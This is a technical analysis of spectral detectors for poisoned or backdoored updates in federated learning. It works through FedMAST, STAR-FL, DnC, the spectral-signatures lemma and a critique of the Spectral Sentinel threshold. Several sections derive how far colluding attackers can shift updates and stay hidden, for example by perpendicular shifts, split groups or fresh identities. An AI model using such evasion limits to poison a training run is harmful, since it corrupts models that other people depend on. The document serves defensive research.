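Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, for 200 rounds. The running score mattered most against a backdoor attack whose updates closely match the direction of honest ones in each layer. The full detector caught 99.7% of these malicious updates, and the backdoor worked on 1.2% of test images. Without the running score, the detector caught 29.6%, and the backdoor worked on 24.1%. A version that scored each round separately and ignored the sign of the deviation caught 34.6%.

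The running score, based on spectral features, flagged none of the malicious updates in another backdoor attack, while the structural and historical measures flagged all of them.

The detection rates come with many false positives. With α between 0.3 and 0.7, FedMAST kept the layer-matching backdoor's success rate between 1.7% and 2.2%, but it rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates. The errors repeatedly affected the same clients. In each of these runs, the server rejected 82% to 93% of the updates from the five honest clients it rejected most often.

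Unusual class proportions do not seem to explain which clients were rejected most often. In a run at α = 0.3, the most common class made up 43.3% of the data for the five most frequently rejected clients and 45.9% for clients overall. Those five clients' classes were also about as evenly mixed as everyone else's, so a server could not have identified them in advance from their label skew.

The percentile rule may contribute to these errors. With 100 eligible clients, about 15 are always above the 85th percentile, and the server flags those whose score is also above 0.5, whether or not there is an attack. An honest client whose updates consistently deviate can therefore stay flagged for many rounds. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the harm. In the α = 0.3 run, it fell from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% in the last round, but a small group of excluded clients could lose much more accuracy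 on their own data without noticeably changing the average.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest adjusting the detector to each client, which could mean comparing a client's new updates with its own past ones. This check would accept an honest client whose updates are always unusual, but also an attacker that had behaved consistently from the beginning.

*STAR-FL* compares each client's update with a moving average of that client's updates and flags those whose direction has changed. In the main tests on evenly divided data, the attackers poisoned their data only every third round, which made their behaviour inconsistent. Attackers who poison every round may not show such a change. In a test with such attackers on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on only 4.3% of images. This does not prove that the check on past behaviour found the attackers, because *STAR-FL* also reverses the model's change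 in coordinates where clients disagree, and with 10% attackers that step alone held the backdoor's success rate to 4.7%.

How the server combines its checks also affects how many honest clients it removes. In the text of *STAR-FL*, the server removes clients flagged by both the grouping and the history check, but in the pseudocode it removes clients flagged by either. If each check independently flagged 10% of honest clients, the first rule would remove 1% of them and the second would remove 19%.

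Any record of past behaviour also takes time to build and depends on clients keeping the same identity. In one test, FedMAST started without stored history and attackers were active from the first round. It accepted their updates for two rounds, and the backdoor worked on about 20% of test images, but it rejected all 98 malicious updates after that. The running spectral score takes longer to become useful, because a client with a one-in-ten chance of being sampled each round makes its fifth appearance around round 50 on average. An attacker who rejoined under a new identity before then would never face that check, though the other measures could still catch it. Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks that reset identities to future work.

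## Calculating when heterogeneity hides an attack

A detector that scores clients along the top eigenvector can find attackers only if that eigenvector points towards them. In the second ten-client round, it pointed elsewhere because honest clients differed more along another direction. The distance attackers can shift their updates before the top eigenvector turns towards them depends on the attacker fraction ε and the top honest variance λ₁.

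### How large a shift can stay hidden

Suppose all the attackers send the same update, at a distance Δ from the honest mean, and honest updates vary only at right angles to the line between that update and the honest mean. As in the earlier calculation for centring, the variance of all the updates along this line is ε(1 − ε)Δ².

In the direction where honest clients differ most, the attackers sit at the honest mean and add nothing. Honest clients have a variance of λ₁ there but make up only a share 1 − ε of the round, so the round's variance is (1 − ε)λ₁. The attackers' direction comes first only if

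ε(1 − ε)Δ² > (1 − ε)λ₁, which means Δ² > λ₁/ε.

Attackers at distance Δ move the average by εΔ. The top direction does not change until Δ reaches √(λ₁/ε), so they can move the average by up to √(ελ₁) before then.

| Attacker fraction ε | Top honest variance λ₁ | Shift at which the top direction changes, √(λ₁/ε) | Largest hidden change in the average, √(ελ₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
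| 0.2 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.16 | 1.26 |

A larger attacker fraction ε makes a shift of a given size easier to see, but it also makes a given amount of damage easier to hide, because each attacker has to shift less to cause it. With λ₁ = 1, a shift of 2 is hidden at ε = 0.2 and visible at ε = 0.4. To move the average by 0.5, however, attackers must shift by 2.5 at ε = 0.2, which is visible, but by only 1.25 at ε = 0.4, which is hidden.

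More heterogeneity helps the attackers in both respects. In the Dirichlet split of Hsu and colleagues, lowering α from 10 to 0.1 multiplies the variance of the clients' class shares by ten. If class skew causes the top honest variance and nothing else changes, the largest hidden change in the average roughly triples. An operator who wants to keep hidden attackers from moving the average by more than 0.3 at ε = 0.2 can also use the formula to find the largest acceptable λ₁, which is 0.3²/0.2 = 0.45.

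"Hidden" here means only that the top direction does not change. The attack still produces an eigenvalue further down the list, which a server could recognise if it knew what honest clients normally produce there. The top eigenvalue does not help detect a hidden attack, because the attack lowers it from λ₁ to (1 − ε)λ₁. An alarm set at λ₁ goes off only when ε(1 − ε)Δ² exceeds λ₁. For ε = 0.2 and λ₁ = 1, that requires a shift above 2.5, while the top direction changes once the shift exceeds about 2.24.

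### The separability lemma

Even when the top eigenvector points towards the attackers, their scores may overlap with those of honest clients. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) includes a lemma that gives a condition under which the scores separate. The paper uses it to find poisoned images in a central dataset, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use it to justify DnC.

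The lemma calls honest and malicious updates ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t on the distance from the overall mean, measured along the top eigenvector, puts fewer than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. That is, fewer than ε of the honest updates lie beyond t and fewer than ε of the malicious ones lie within it. If σ² bounds the variance of both groups in every direction, the lemma promises separability whenever

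Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The shift does not have to be at right angles to the honest spread.

The proof begins by splitting up the variance of the whole round along any direction. It is (1 − ε) times the honest variance, plus ε times the attackers' variance, plus ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between the two means along that direction. Along the line joining the means, the total is at least ε(1 − ε)Δ². The top eigenvector must have at least this much variance. If g is the distance between the means along the top eigenvector, then

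ε(1 − ε)Δ² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)g².

Putting in σ² ≤ εΔ²/6 gives g² ≥ ⅔Δ² for any ε below one half. The top eigenvector therefore preserves at least 82% of the distance between the groups, and g is at least 2σ/√ε. (Both papers print a smaller value, √2·σ/√ε, which is too small for the next step, but their own algebra gives the larger one.)

Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most a share ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from that group's mean, whatever the distribution. If two groups' means are 2σ/√ε apart, the ranges within σ/√ε of each mean therefore meet at the midpoint without overlapping.

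However, the detector measures distances from the overall mean, which is closer to the honest clients than to the attackers but not at the honest mean. Apart from a share ε, honest updates lie within εg + σ/√ε of it and malicious ones lie beyond (1 − ε)g − σ/√ε. A threshold fits between these two distances only if (1 − 2ε)g ≥ 2σ/√ε. Both published proofs leave out the factor 1 − 2ε. With it included, the argument requires

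Δ² ≥ (σ²/ε) · (4/(1 − 2ε)² + 1/(1 − ε)).

The multiplier in the second bracket is 6.0 at ε = 0.05, 7.4 at 0.1, 12.4 at 0.2 and 102 at 0.4.

A small example shows that 6 is not always enough. Let ε = 0.4 and σ = 1, and let half of each group lie 1 above its own mean and half 1 below. A shift of √15, or 3.87, meets the lemma's condition and puts the overall mean 1.55 from the honest mean. Half the honest clients are then 2.55 from the overall mean, while half the attackers are only 1.32 from it, so no threshold keeps the misclassified share below 40% in both groups. Tran and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary" and say that others would not change the lemma's meaning. That is reasonable when 5–10% of images are poisoned, as in their study, but not for a federation that expects 40% of its clients to be attackers.

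### What separability is worth in practice

Separability also guarantees less than Shejwalkar and Houmansadr claim. They say that removing the share ε of updates with the largest projections removes the malicious ones. But with 20 attackers among 100 clients, the definition allows up to 15 honest clients beyond the threshold and up to 3 attackers within it. The 20 highest scorers could then be 15 honest clients and 5 attackers, and removing them would lower the attacker fraction only from 20% to 19%. To be sure of removing every attacker beyond the threshold, the server would have to drop 35 clients.

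These are worst cases, and detection can be much easier on real data. Tran and colleagues report measurements that can be used to check both conditions. In one experiment, they added 500 aeroplane images, marked with a backdoor trigger and labelled as birds, to 5,000 bird images from CIFAR-10, then examined the features a trained network computed from them. The poisoned images moved the mean by 6.19, and since ε was 1/11, the shift was about 68. The clean birds had a top variance of about 285, so the top direction should change at a shift of 56, while the lemma requires at least 137. The actual shift was half of what the lemma requires, but removing the highest-scoring images left only 7 of the 500 poisoned ones. With cars labelled as cats, the shift was 81, the two thresholds were 48 and 117, and no poisoned images remained.

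Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied clean class by merging cats and dogs into "pets" and adding cars with a trigger. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Two equal honest groups at a distance h from each other add h²/4 to the variance, so at ε = 1/11 they hide a perpendicular shift only if h is more than about 60% of the shift's size. The result suggests that cats and dogs were closer together than this threshold in the network's features. Tran and colleagues explain that training amplifies a trigger because it strongly predicts the label. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) relies on this effect to find poisoned samples in federated learning. A client's whole update does not necessarily amplify an attack in the same way, and when Tran and colleagues applied their method to raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

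The lemma also does not establish how much harm an attacker can do below its threshold. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that malicious updates which fail the condition have no effect on the model's accuracy. But at the threshold, attackers move the average by √(6ε)σ, or 1.1σ at ε = 0.2. This shift may be harmless when honest updates are similar and σ is small compared with the mean update. DnC's collapse on FEMNIST suggests that it is harmful when σ is large. The plots in their paper do not show whether their claim is right, because they compare the squared shift with the squared length of the mean honest update rather than with σ²/ε.

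### Which variance to use

The σ² in the lemma must cover all the variation between honest updates, including variation from differences in clients' data. A server that estimated σ² from one client's updates on many batches would measure only sampling noise.

The variance between honest updates along any direction is the average variance within clients plus the variance of the clients' expected updates. Suppose these are 1 and 8 in the worst direction. Then σ² is 9, and with ε = 0.2 the lemma's printed condition requires a shift of 16.4. Using only the within-client variance would give 5.5, which would imply that undetected attackers could move the average by at most 1.1, when they might move it by 3.3.

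Data and Diggavi make the same separation in their proof. They first bound how far honest gradients scatter around each client's own expected gradient. The filter instead measures deviations from a common mean, and replacing the clients' separate expected gradients with that mean adds the 16κ² term to their bound on the top honest eigenvalue. Their error guarantee has the same form as √(ελ₁), apart from a safety margin added to ε. Removing clients repeatedly therefore improves on a single pass, but the guarantee still depends on honest variance.

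### The limit from having few clients

Sampling noise requires a separate calculation because it is present in every direction, including the attackers' direction. The lemma describes whole distributions, but Tran and colleagues' finite-sample version needs on the order of d·log(n)/ε updates. With d = 10,000, the number of coordinates that DnC sampled, and ε = 0.2, d/ε alone is 50,000, while a round may have 50 clients.

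With so few clients, noise can swallow an attack entirely. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, showed that extra variance in one direction produces a separate eigenvalue only above a critical size. This is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition. If the noise has variance s² in every coordinate, the extra variance must exceed

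s²√(d/n).

Below this value, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise bulk, where it would be without an attack. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, and they conjectured the same critical value for real data. Baik and Silverstein, in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved it for real data that need not be Gaussian, including when d is larger than n. In their simulations with 1,000 samples of 2,000 variables, the predicted top eigenvalue was 6.67, and the observed values were 6.40 with Gaussian data and 6.73 with entries of ±1.

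Attackers with a common shift add ε(1 − ε)Δ², so they become visible only if

Δ > s(d/n)^¼ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

With n = 50, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, the critical variance is 14.1s², and the shift must exceed 9.4s to be detectable in the spectrum. The noise in a single update has a typical length of 100s. A shift of 9.4s at right angles to the noise lengthens the update to only 100.4s, well within the normal variation.

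Such a shift can still do harm. It moves the average of the 50 updates by 1.9s in one direction, which is 13 times the noise of 0.14s along that direction. The noise is larger than the shift only when measured over all 10,000 directions, where its length is about 14s. The attackers can also repeat the same shift every round, while the noise changes.

Because the smallest visible shift depends on the fourth root of the number of clients, halving it takes 16 times as many clients. Larger batches are more effective when clients send single gradients, since using four times as many examples halves s and therefore the smallest visible shift. A larger model raises the smallest visible shift, to about 66s with 25 million weights and the same 50 clients.

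Just above the transition, the server can estimate who the attackers are more accurately than the direction in which they are pushing. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) derives formulas for how closely the top singular vectors match the true ones. The table applies these formulas, and Baik and Silverstein's formula for the eigenvalue, to the example with 50 clients. The match is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true vectors, so 1 is perfect and 0 means they are unrelated.

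| Shift | Top eigenvalue | Match for clients' positions | Match for the direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4s | 229s² | 0 | 0 |
| 13.3s | 236s² | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 18.8s | 261s² | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 29.7s | 344s² | 0.98 | 0.41 |

At a shift of 13.3s, the top eigenvalue is only 3% above the edge, but the clients' positions along its eigenvector reflect the true grouping fairly well. The estimated direction is 72 degrees from the true one, so subtracting the average's component along it would leave about 95% of the attackers' push in place. The server would do better to remove high-scoring clients.

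The gap widens as models grow. *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios* (2021) proves that matrices with far more columns than rows still have a transition when signal strength is suitably rescaled. On that scale, the top singular vectors along the longer side, here the model's weights, become uncorrelated with the true signal. With 25 million weights, an attack at twice the critical variance gives a match of 0.75 for the clients' positions and 0.002 for the direction.

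These figures assume equal, independent noise in every coordinate. If the 10,000 weights move together in 100 groups of 100, as in the earlier example, the critical variance rises from 14.1s² to 141s². A shift within the 100 directions in which the groups move is then visible only above about 30s.

A server usually faces both noise and heterogeneity, so the larger of the two limits applies. Suppose differences in honest clients' data add a variance of 50s² to their updates in one direction. With 10,000 independent weights, attackers produce a separate eigenvalue once their shift passes 9.4s, but that eigenvalue ranks second until the shift reaches √(50/0.2)·s, or about 16s.

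### Shifts that do not fit the assumptions

The first calculation assumed a shift at right angles to the honest spread. If attackers instead shift along it, the top direction may point towards them from the start and still not separate them from honest clients. Suppose 80 honest clients follow a bell curve with variance 1 along the top direction, and 20 attackers shift by 2 along it. About 11 honest clients are farther from the overall mean than any attacker. If DnC drops 20 clients, it removes these 11 and only 9 attackers. The resulting average is about 0.42 from the honest mean, compared with 0.40 with no filter.

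A smaller shift along the direction in which honest updates vary most can leave the top eigenvalue no higher than before. The variance in this direction is (1 − ε)λ₁ + ε(1 − ε)Δ², which is at most λ₁ when Δ² ≤ λ₁/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.2 and λ₁ = 1, attackers can therefore move the average by 0.22. This is half of what they could hide perpendicular to this direction, but inspecting the lower eigenvalues would not reveal it.

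Attackers may also split into two or more equal groups with perpendicular shifts of the same size. Each group can then move farther before one of their directions has the largest variance, but their shifts combine less effectively. Together they can move the average by up to √(ε(1 − ε)λ₁), or 0.40 at ε = 0.2 and λ₁ = 1, slightly less than the 0.45 a single group can achieve. Splitting helps them more against a detector that makes only one pass, such as DnC.

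The calculation with noise assumes that attackers' updates are as noisy as honest ones. If ten of the 50 clients send identical updates instead, those updates lack the variance that noise adds to each honest one. In the example with 10,000 weights, they would need a shift of more than 30s, rather than 9.4s, to produce the top eigenvalue. But they are clearly visible at the bottom of the spectrum, because they give K ten zero eigenvalues instead of the one that centring normally produces. A server can catch them by checking for pairs of clients whose updates are almost the same, since noise would put two honest updates about 141s apart.

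A small group of honest clients can also hide attackers, because the same formulas apply to both groups. Suppose the honest clients' largest variance in any direction, λ₁, is 1, and 20 of 100 clients are attackers with a shift of 2.5 perpendicular to that direction. The top direction points to the attackers because their shift exceeds the smallest visible shift, 2.24. Now suppose 5 of the 80 honest clients have unusual data that puts them at a distance of 6 from the other 75, in a third direction. This raises λ₁ to about 2.1 and the smallest visible shift to 3.2, which is above the attackers' 2.5. The top direction then points to the five unusual clients, and a detector removes them first.

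## Checking the claim of a sharp detection threshold

The limits calculated so far depend on how far attackers shift their updates and how much honest updates vary. Mishra proposed a much simpler limit in December 2025 with the Spectral Sentinel detector. According to Mishra, the server can find attackers when σ²f² is below 0.25, where f is the attacker fraction ε and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of honest updates in any one coordinate. Above 0.25, Mishra claims, no test that uses only the updates can reliably find them. An operator could use such a limit to decide in advance whether to attempt detection. But the detection table covers only values far below 0.25, and the formula leaves out the size of the attack and gives a different result when the units of the gradients change.

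### How Spectral Sentinel works

Spectral Sentinel treats honest updates as noise whose eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Compress the updates with Frequent Directions and compute their eigenvalues.
2. Fit a Marchenko-Pastur law, using a sliding window of 50 rounds to follow changes during training.
3. Measure the misfit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.
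4. Look for eigenvalues beyond the law's upper edge.
5. Drop the clients that seem responsible and average the rest.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference, across all values, between the share of eigenvalues below a value and the share that the law predicts. A round of 50 clients has 49 non-zero eigenvalues after centring. With 49 observations, the test rejects the law at the 5% level when the distance exceeds about 0.19, the critical value in the standard table.

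The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is poor at finding colluding attackers. A group that pushes in one direction adds one large eigenvalue, which, whatever its size, changes the observed shares by only 1/49, or about 0.02. It would take about ten such eigenvalues to exceed the test's threshold of 0.19. Detecting most coordinated attacks therefore depends on the check for eigenvalues beyond the edge. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is mainly sensitive to the shape of the bulk, which honest clients can also distort.

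The standard table also assumes that the law was not fitted to the data being tested. Keutelian (1991), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test When Parameters Are Estimated From Data*, points out that the table no longer applies after fitting, and describes how to simulate the correct distribution of distances. *Parametric Bootstrap of Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test* (2024) illustrates the mistake by drawing 200 numbers from a normal distribution, estimating the mean and standard deviation from them, and testing the same numbers against the fitted curve. The distance is 0.044, with a p-value of 0.83. Fitting pulls the curve towards the data, so distances are smaller than the table assumes and the test misses real misfits.

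A server could correct this by simulating many noise matrices with the same numbers of clients and weights, refitting the law to each, and recording the distances. The simulation would also account for the eigenvalues of one matrix being spaced more evenly than independent draws, which should put the correct limit well below 0.19.

Some of the evidence for power laws in real gradients may need the same correction. Xie and colleagues accepted a power law when the distance was below 0.043. Their distances were about 0.02 for LeNet and about 0.042 for the two-layer network. If they estimated the exponent from the same eigenvalues, a corrected test might reject the power law for the two-layer network.

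### What Mishra reports

The detection table covers attacker fractions from 10% to 49%. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the variance bound in each test, calculated by dividing σ²f² by f².

| Attacker fraction f | σ²f² | Detection rate | False positive rate | Implied σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0026 | 97.7% | 2.0% | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.0176 | 97.5% | 2.0% | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.0250 | 98.1% | 2.0% | 0.28 |
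| 40% | 0.0338 | 96.3% | 2.0% | 0.21 |
| 49% | 0.0556 | 98.1% | 2.0% | 0.23 |

The largest value of σ²f² is less than a quarter of the supposed threshold of 0.25. Detection shows no trend as σ²f² rises twentyfold, which is consistent with a sudden drop at the threshold but also with σ²f² having no effect on detection.

Mishra separately reports that detection falls from 97% to 45% at 0.25, but does not give the attacker fraction, the variance or the false positive rate for the runs above that value. A 45% detection rate would not show that detection is impossible. If the false positive rate stayed at 2%, a server with 20 attackers among 50 clients would, on average, catch nine attackers per round and wrongly flag fewer than one honest client. Detection would be equivalent to random guessing only if the server also flagged 45% of honest clients.

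Other results cover attackers who try to move as far as possible from the average update without failing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. When σ²f² was below 0.20, the server detected 96.7% of them, with 2.3% false positives. Between 0.20 and 0.25, it detected 88.4%. This suggests that detection declines gradually before the threshold, at least against these attackers.

Mishra also compared the accuracy of trained models, using a 25-million-weight image classifier and 50 clients, 40% of them attackers. Averaged over twelve attacks, accuracy was 78.4% with Spectral Sentinel, 63.4% with the best baselines and 48.4% with plain averaging, compared with 84.9% without an attack. With a smaller image model and 32 clients, 30% of them attackers, accuracy was 76.3% with Spectral Sentinel, 58.4% with the best baseline and 81.7% without an attack. In the largest test, 64 clients, 35% of them attackers,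 fine-tuned GPT-2-Medium, a language model with 345 million weights. The model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts text better, was 24.3 with Spectral Sentinel, at least 52.8 with the baselines and 21.1 without an attack.

Several of the eleven baselines have identical mean accuracies over the twelve attacks, which is unlikely for defences that work in different ways. Four have a mean of 63.4%, another four have 58.4%, and the median and plain averaging both have 48.4%. FLTrust and FLAME have the same mean, but on the one attack for which Mishra lists some of the defences separately, they reached 55.7% and 63.2%. The comparison counts 144 experiments for 12 attacks and 12 methods, which is one per combination, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between repeated runs. Publishing the logs of individual runs in the code repository that the paper cites would show whether the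 ties are genuine.

Other figures are hard to reconcile. The abstract mentions models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but the largest one in the experiments has 345 million. Reported accuracy reaches 89.5% in some tests of the detector's settings, which is higher than either image model reached without an attack. An easier dataset could explain this, but Mishra does not name one for those tests.

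### A threshold that changes with the units

Since f is below one half, f² is below one quarter, so σ²f² can reach 0.25 only if σ² is greater than 1. Reaching it would require a σ² of about 1.56 with 40% attackers and 25 with 10%. The σ² values in the detection table are between 0.21 and 0.44, so no attacker fraction below one half would reach the threshold.

Whether σ² is above or below 1 depends on the scale of the gradients. Multiplying the training loss by 10 multiplies every gradient by 10 and σ² by 100. In the last row of the detection table, this would raise σ²f² from 0.0556 to 5.56, far above the supposed limit. But the server could divide every update by 10 and recover the original updates, so the change cannot have made the attackers harder to find.

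Rescaling can also make the rule overstate what the server can detect. If the server normalises every update to length 1, each coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and its variance is at most 1. σ²f² is then always below 0.25, so under the rule the server can detect attackers in every round, even if they copy honest updates exactly. In one test, Mishra combined the detector with gradient clipping at σ = 0.15. If σ bounds the standard deviation there too, σ²f² cannot exceed 0.0057, whatever the clients' data look like.

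The formula also leaves out the size of the attackers' shift, Δ. Suppose 50 clients send updates of 10,000 weights, with independent noise of variance σ² in each weight, and the attackers add a common shift to equally noisy updates. If σ² is 1 and 40% of clients are attackers, σ²f² is 0.16, so detection should work according to the formula. But the shift produces a separate eigenvalue only if Δ is above about 7.7, so attackers can use a shift of 5, which moves the average by 2, without producing one. If σ² is 9 and 20% are attackers, σ²f² is 0.36, so detection should be impossible according to the formula. But a shift above about 28 produces a separate eigenvalue, so attackers who shift by 40 can be detected.

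Mishra's own results also suggest that the type of attack matters. Detection fell to 73.2% when attackers coordinated low-rank changes to particular blocks of a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2. The rule has no term that could account for this drop.

σ²f² does have a meaning, but as a measure of harm. If every attacker shifts by σ in the same direction, the average moves by fσ, and σ²f² is the square of that movement. The supposed threshold therefore corresponds to moving the average by 0.5 in whatever units the gradients use. Attackers can often hide a larger movement, since a shift at right angles to the main honest variation can move the average by √(ελ₁) before the top direction changes.

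The paper also certifies protection against at most 38% attackers, although it reports successful detection at 49%. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because a certificate must cover attacks that an experiment did not try. But the certificate uses the same condition, σ²f² < 0.25, and a limit of 38% corresponds to σ² = 1.73. This is about four to eight times the variances in the detection table, and at those variances the condition would allow any attacker fraction below one half.

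Mishra calls this certificate 2.5 times as strong as those of two other defences, which tolerate 15% attackers. Their certificates cover model changes of length up to 0.1, whereas Mishra's depends on the variance of honest updates. Because the guarantees hold under different conditions, comparing the percentages does not show which defence is stronger.

### Bounded variance is not enough

The threshold relies on the eigenvalues of honest clients' updates following the Marchenko-Pastur law, but these updates can satisfy Mishra's bound on each coordinate's variance and still have eigenvalues that don't follow the law.

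Yaskov (2015), in *The necessary and sufficient conditions in the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, studies random vectors whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. These vectors follow the Marchenko-Pastur law only if their squared length divided by the number of coordinates approaches a single value as the dimension grows. Updates from honest clients therefore need to have nearly equal lengths, though this alone is not sufficient. Yaskov proves that for the law to hold for every lower-dimensional projection of the data as well, the squared lengths of those projections must concentrate in the same way.

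Clients with different noise levels violate the condition on length. Suppose 50 honest clients each send 10,000 weights, and the noise in each weight has variance 0.5 for 25 of the clients and 1.5 for the other 25. The average variance is 1, for which the law predicts eigenvalues between 173 and 229. The actual eigenvalues fall into two groups, at roughly 90 to 110 and 270 to 330, so all of them are outside the predicted band and half are above it.

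Mishra also appears to have inverted the law's aspect ratio, which should be d/n. With 25 million weights and 50 clients, honest eigenvalues should lie near 500,000σ². The inverted ratio puts the edges at 0.997σ² and 1.003σ², so every honest eigenvalue would look like an extreme outlier. The inverted ratio would be correct if the server divided the covariance matrix by the number of weights instead of the number of clients, so the error may be only in the notation, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would have to check.

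### Attackers who match the honest mean

The argument that detection is impossible when σ²f² is above 0.25 uses attackers whose updates have the same mean as honest clients' updates. If the rest of the distribution also matches, no test on the updates can tell the two groups apart. But this is also true when σ²f² is 0.01, so the argument doesn't support a threshold at 0.25.

It also describes attackers who do little damage, since a shift of zero leaves the average unchanged in expectation. An argument for a meaningful limit would have to show that attackers can remain hidden while moving the average by a definite amount, and that this becomes possible at the threshold and not before.

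The paper's result about training speed has similar problems. Mishra gives the error after T rounds as order σf/√T + f²/T. With no attackers, f is zero, so the expression is zero even after one round. Even training without attackers takes more than one round, so the formula can at most describe the extra error that attackers cause. The formula also falls to zero as T grows, but *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* proves that, when honest clients' data differ, attackers can cause an error that further training does not remove.

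### Detection with privacy noise

Mishra reports that noise added for differential privacy makes detection possible beyond the threshold. Differential privacy limits how much one training example can change the probability of any outcome. The tests used a privacy budget of 8, which lets one example change that probability by a factor of up to e⁸, or about 3,000, so the protection is weak.

Below the threshold, the noise slightly reduced the detection rate, from 96.7% to 94.5% when σ²f² was under 0.20 and from 88.4% to 85.2% when it was between 0.20 and 0.25. Above 0.25, the table lists detection as "Impossible" without noise but 82.5% with it. Mishra writes in the text that the noise extends the method to σ²f² = 0.35, and explains that it disrupts coordination between attackers while honest updates still follow the Marchenko-Pastur law.

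Whether this contradicts the impossibility claim depends on who adds the noise. Suppose a trusted program adds it to every update, including the attackers', before the server sees them. The server could have added the same noise itself and run the same detector, so if detection works on the noisy updates, it was also possible from the original ones, which contradicts the claim.

In local differential privacy, each honest client adds its own noise before sending its update. A Byzantine client can add similar noise or leave it out. Noise of equal variance in every coordinate makes a common shift harder to detect in the spectrum. If this noise doubles the total noise variance, the smallest detectable shift rises by about 41%.

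Earlier theory also showed that this kind of noise makes robustness harder to guarantee. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studied aggregation rules such as Krum using a standard condition for robustness. For one rule, it could guarantee the condition only when the attacker fraction was at most of order b/(√d + b), where b is the batch size and d is the number of weights. With 25 million weights and batches of 100, this is about 2%, ignoring a constant. The later *Trilemma* analysis notes that the condition is stricter than necessary, but still proves that combining privacy with robustness adds an error beyond what each causes separately.

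A weaker threat model could explain why noise helped in Mishra's tests. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* describes two weaker models in which the conflict disappears. In one, clients trust the server with their data and need privacy only when the server publishes the model. In the other, attackers can corrupt their data before the noise is added but cannot change the noisy result. Neither covers a Byzantine client that can send any update to a server that clients don't trust.

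Noise can also limit what attackers learn from honest updates. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found that this can change how noise affects generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. With weak privacy, adding noise increased the error because it interfered with robust aggregation. Once privacy was strong enough that attackers could not tell whether a particular example was in an honest client's data, they became less effective and more noise reduced the error.

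This somewhat supports the idea that noise can weaken attackers, but not Mishra's particular result. A privacy budget of 8 probably falls in the weak-privacy range, and Boudou and colleagues measured generalisation, not detection. If Mishra's attackers did have less information in the tests with noise, those tests should be compared with tests without noise in which the attackers are equally uninformed. The table's "Impossible" entry describes much better informed attackers.

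Privacy noise can help a spectral detector. If the noise is much larger than the other variation in the updates, the spectrum of honest updates comes close to the Marchenko-Pastur law with a known variance. The law's upper edge is then a reliable alarm threshold. This reduces false alarms, but the noise also hides smaller attacks.

### An experiment that would show a transition

Even without the threshold, Mishra's results may show that the detector works well against particular attacks in particular federations. An eigenvalue beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge is still a useful warning when honest updates are close to independent noise. The transition that Baik and colleagues found also applies in that case, but it depends on how much variance attackers add relative to the noise.

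*A Federated Many-to-One Hopfield model for associative Neural Networks* (Alessandrelli, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tests a transition of this kind in a federated simulation. A Hopfield network stores patterns and recalls them from incomplete or noisy copies. In the simulation, each pattern is a list of 1s and −1s. Each client receives noisy copies of some hidden patterns and sends the server a matrix showing which entries tend to agree. The server combines these matrices and tries to recover the patterns from the eigenvectors of the result.

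The strength of a pattern is

κ = πr²/(1 − r²),

where π is the share of examples that come from it and each entry of an example is correct with probability (1 + r)/2. For patterns of N entries and M examples in total, theory predicts a separate eigenvalue only if κ is greater than √(N/M). For instance, if 90% of entries are correct, r is 0.8, and a pattern behind 20% of the examples has κ = 0.36. With N = 400, it should become visible at about 3,200 examples.

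Alessandrelli and colleagues ran simulations with 400, 1,600 and 6,400 examples and compared the results with formulas that predict the eigenvalues. Patterns weaker than the threshold produced almost no separate eigenvalues. For three stronger patterns, the formula explained 95.5% to 97.7% of the variation in the measured eigenvalues, averaged over 50 trials. The match between the eigenvectors and the true patterns typically differed from the prediction by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

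Unlike σ²f², κ is a signal-to-noise ratio, so it does not depend on the units of the data. The test also covers both sides of the threshold and predicts more than a single drop. But the large eigenvalues come from patterns that the server wants to learn, so the result does not show that the server could distinguish attackers from unusual honest clients.

A similar experiment on Byzantine clients could start with 50 clients, 10,000 weights and independent noise of variance s². The predicted smallest visible shifts are 12.5s for 10% attackers, 9.4s for 20% and 7.7s for 40%. The experiment would test shifts from well below to well above each value, and use rounds without attackers to set the false positive rate at 2%. If the transition is real, and the detection rate is plotted against the shift divided by its predicted minimum, all three curves should rise near 1. The rise should become steeper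 with more clients and weights if the ratio of weights to clients stays the same, and multiplying every update by 10 should not change the detection rates.

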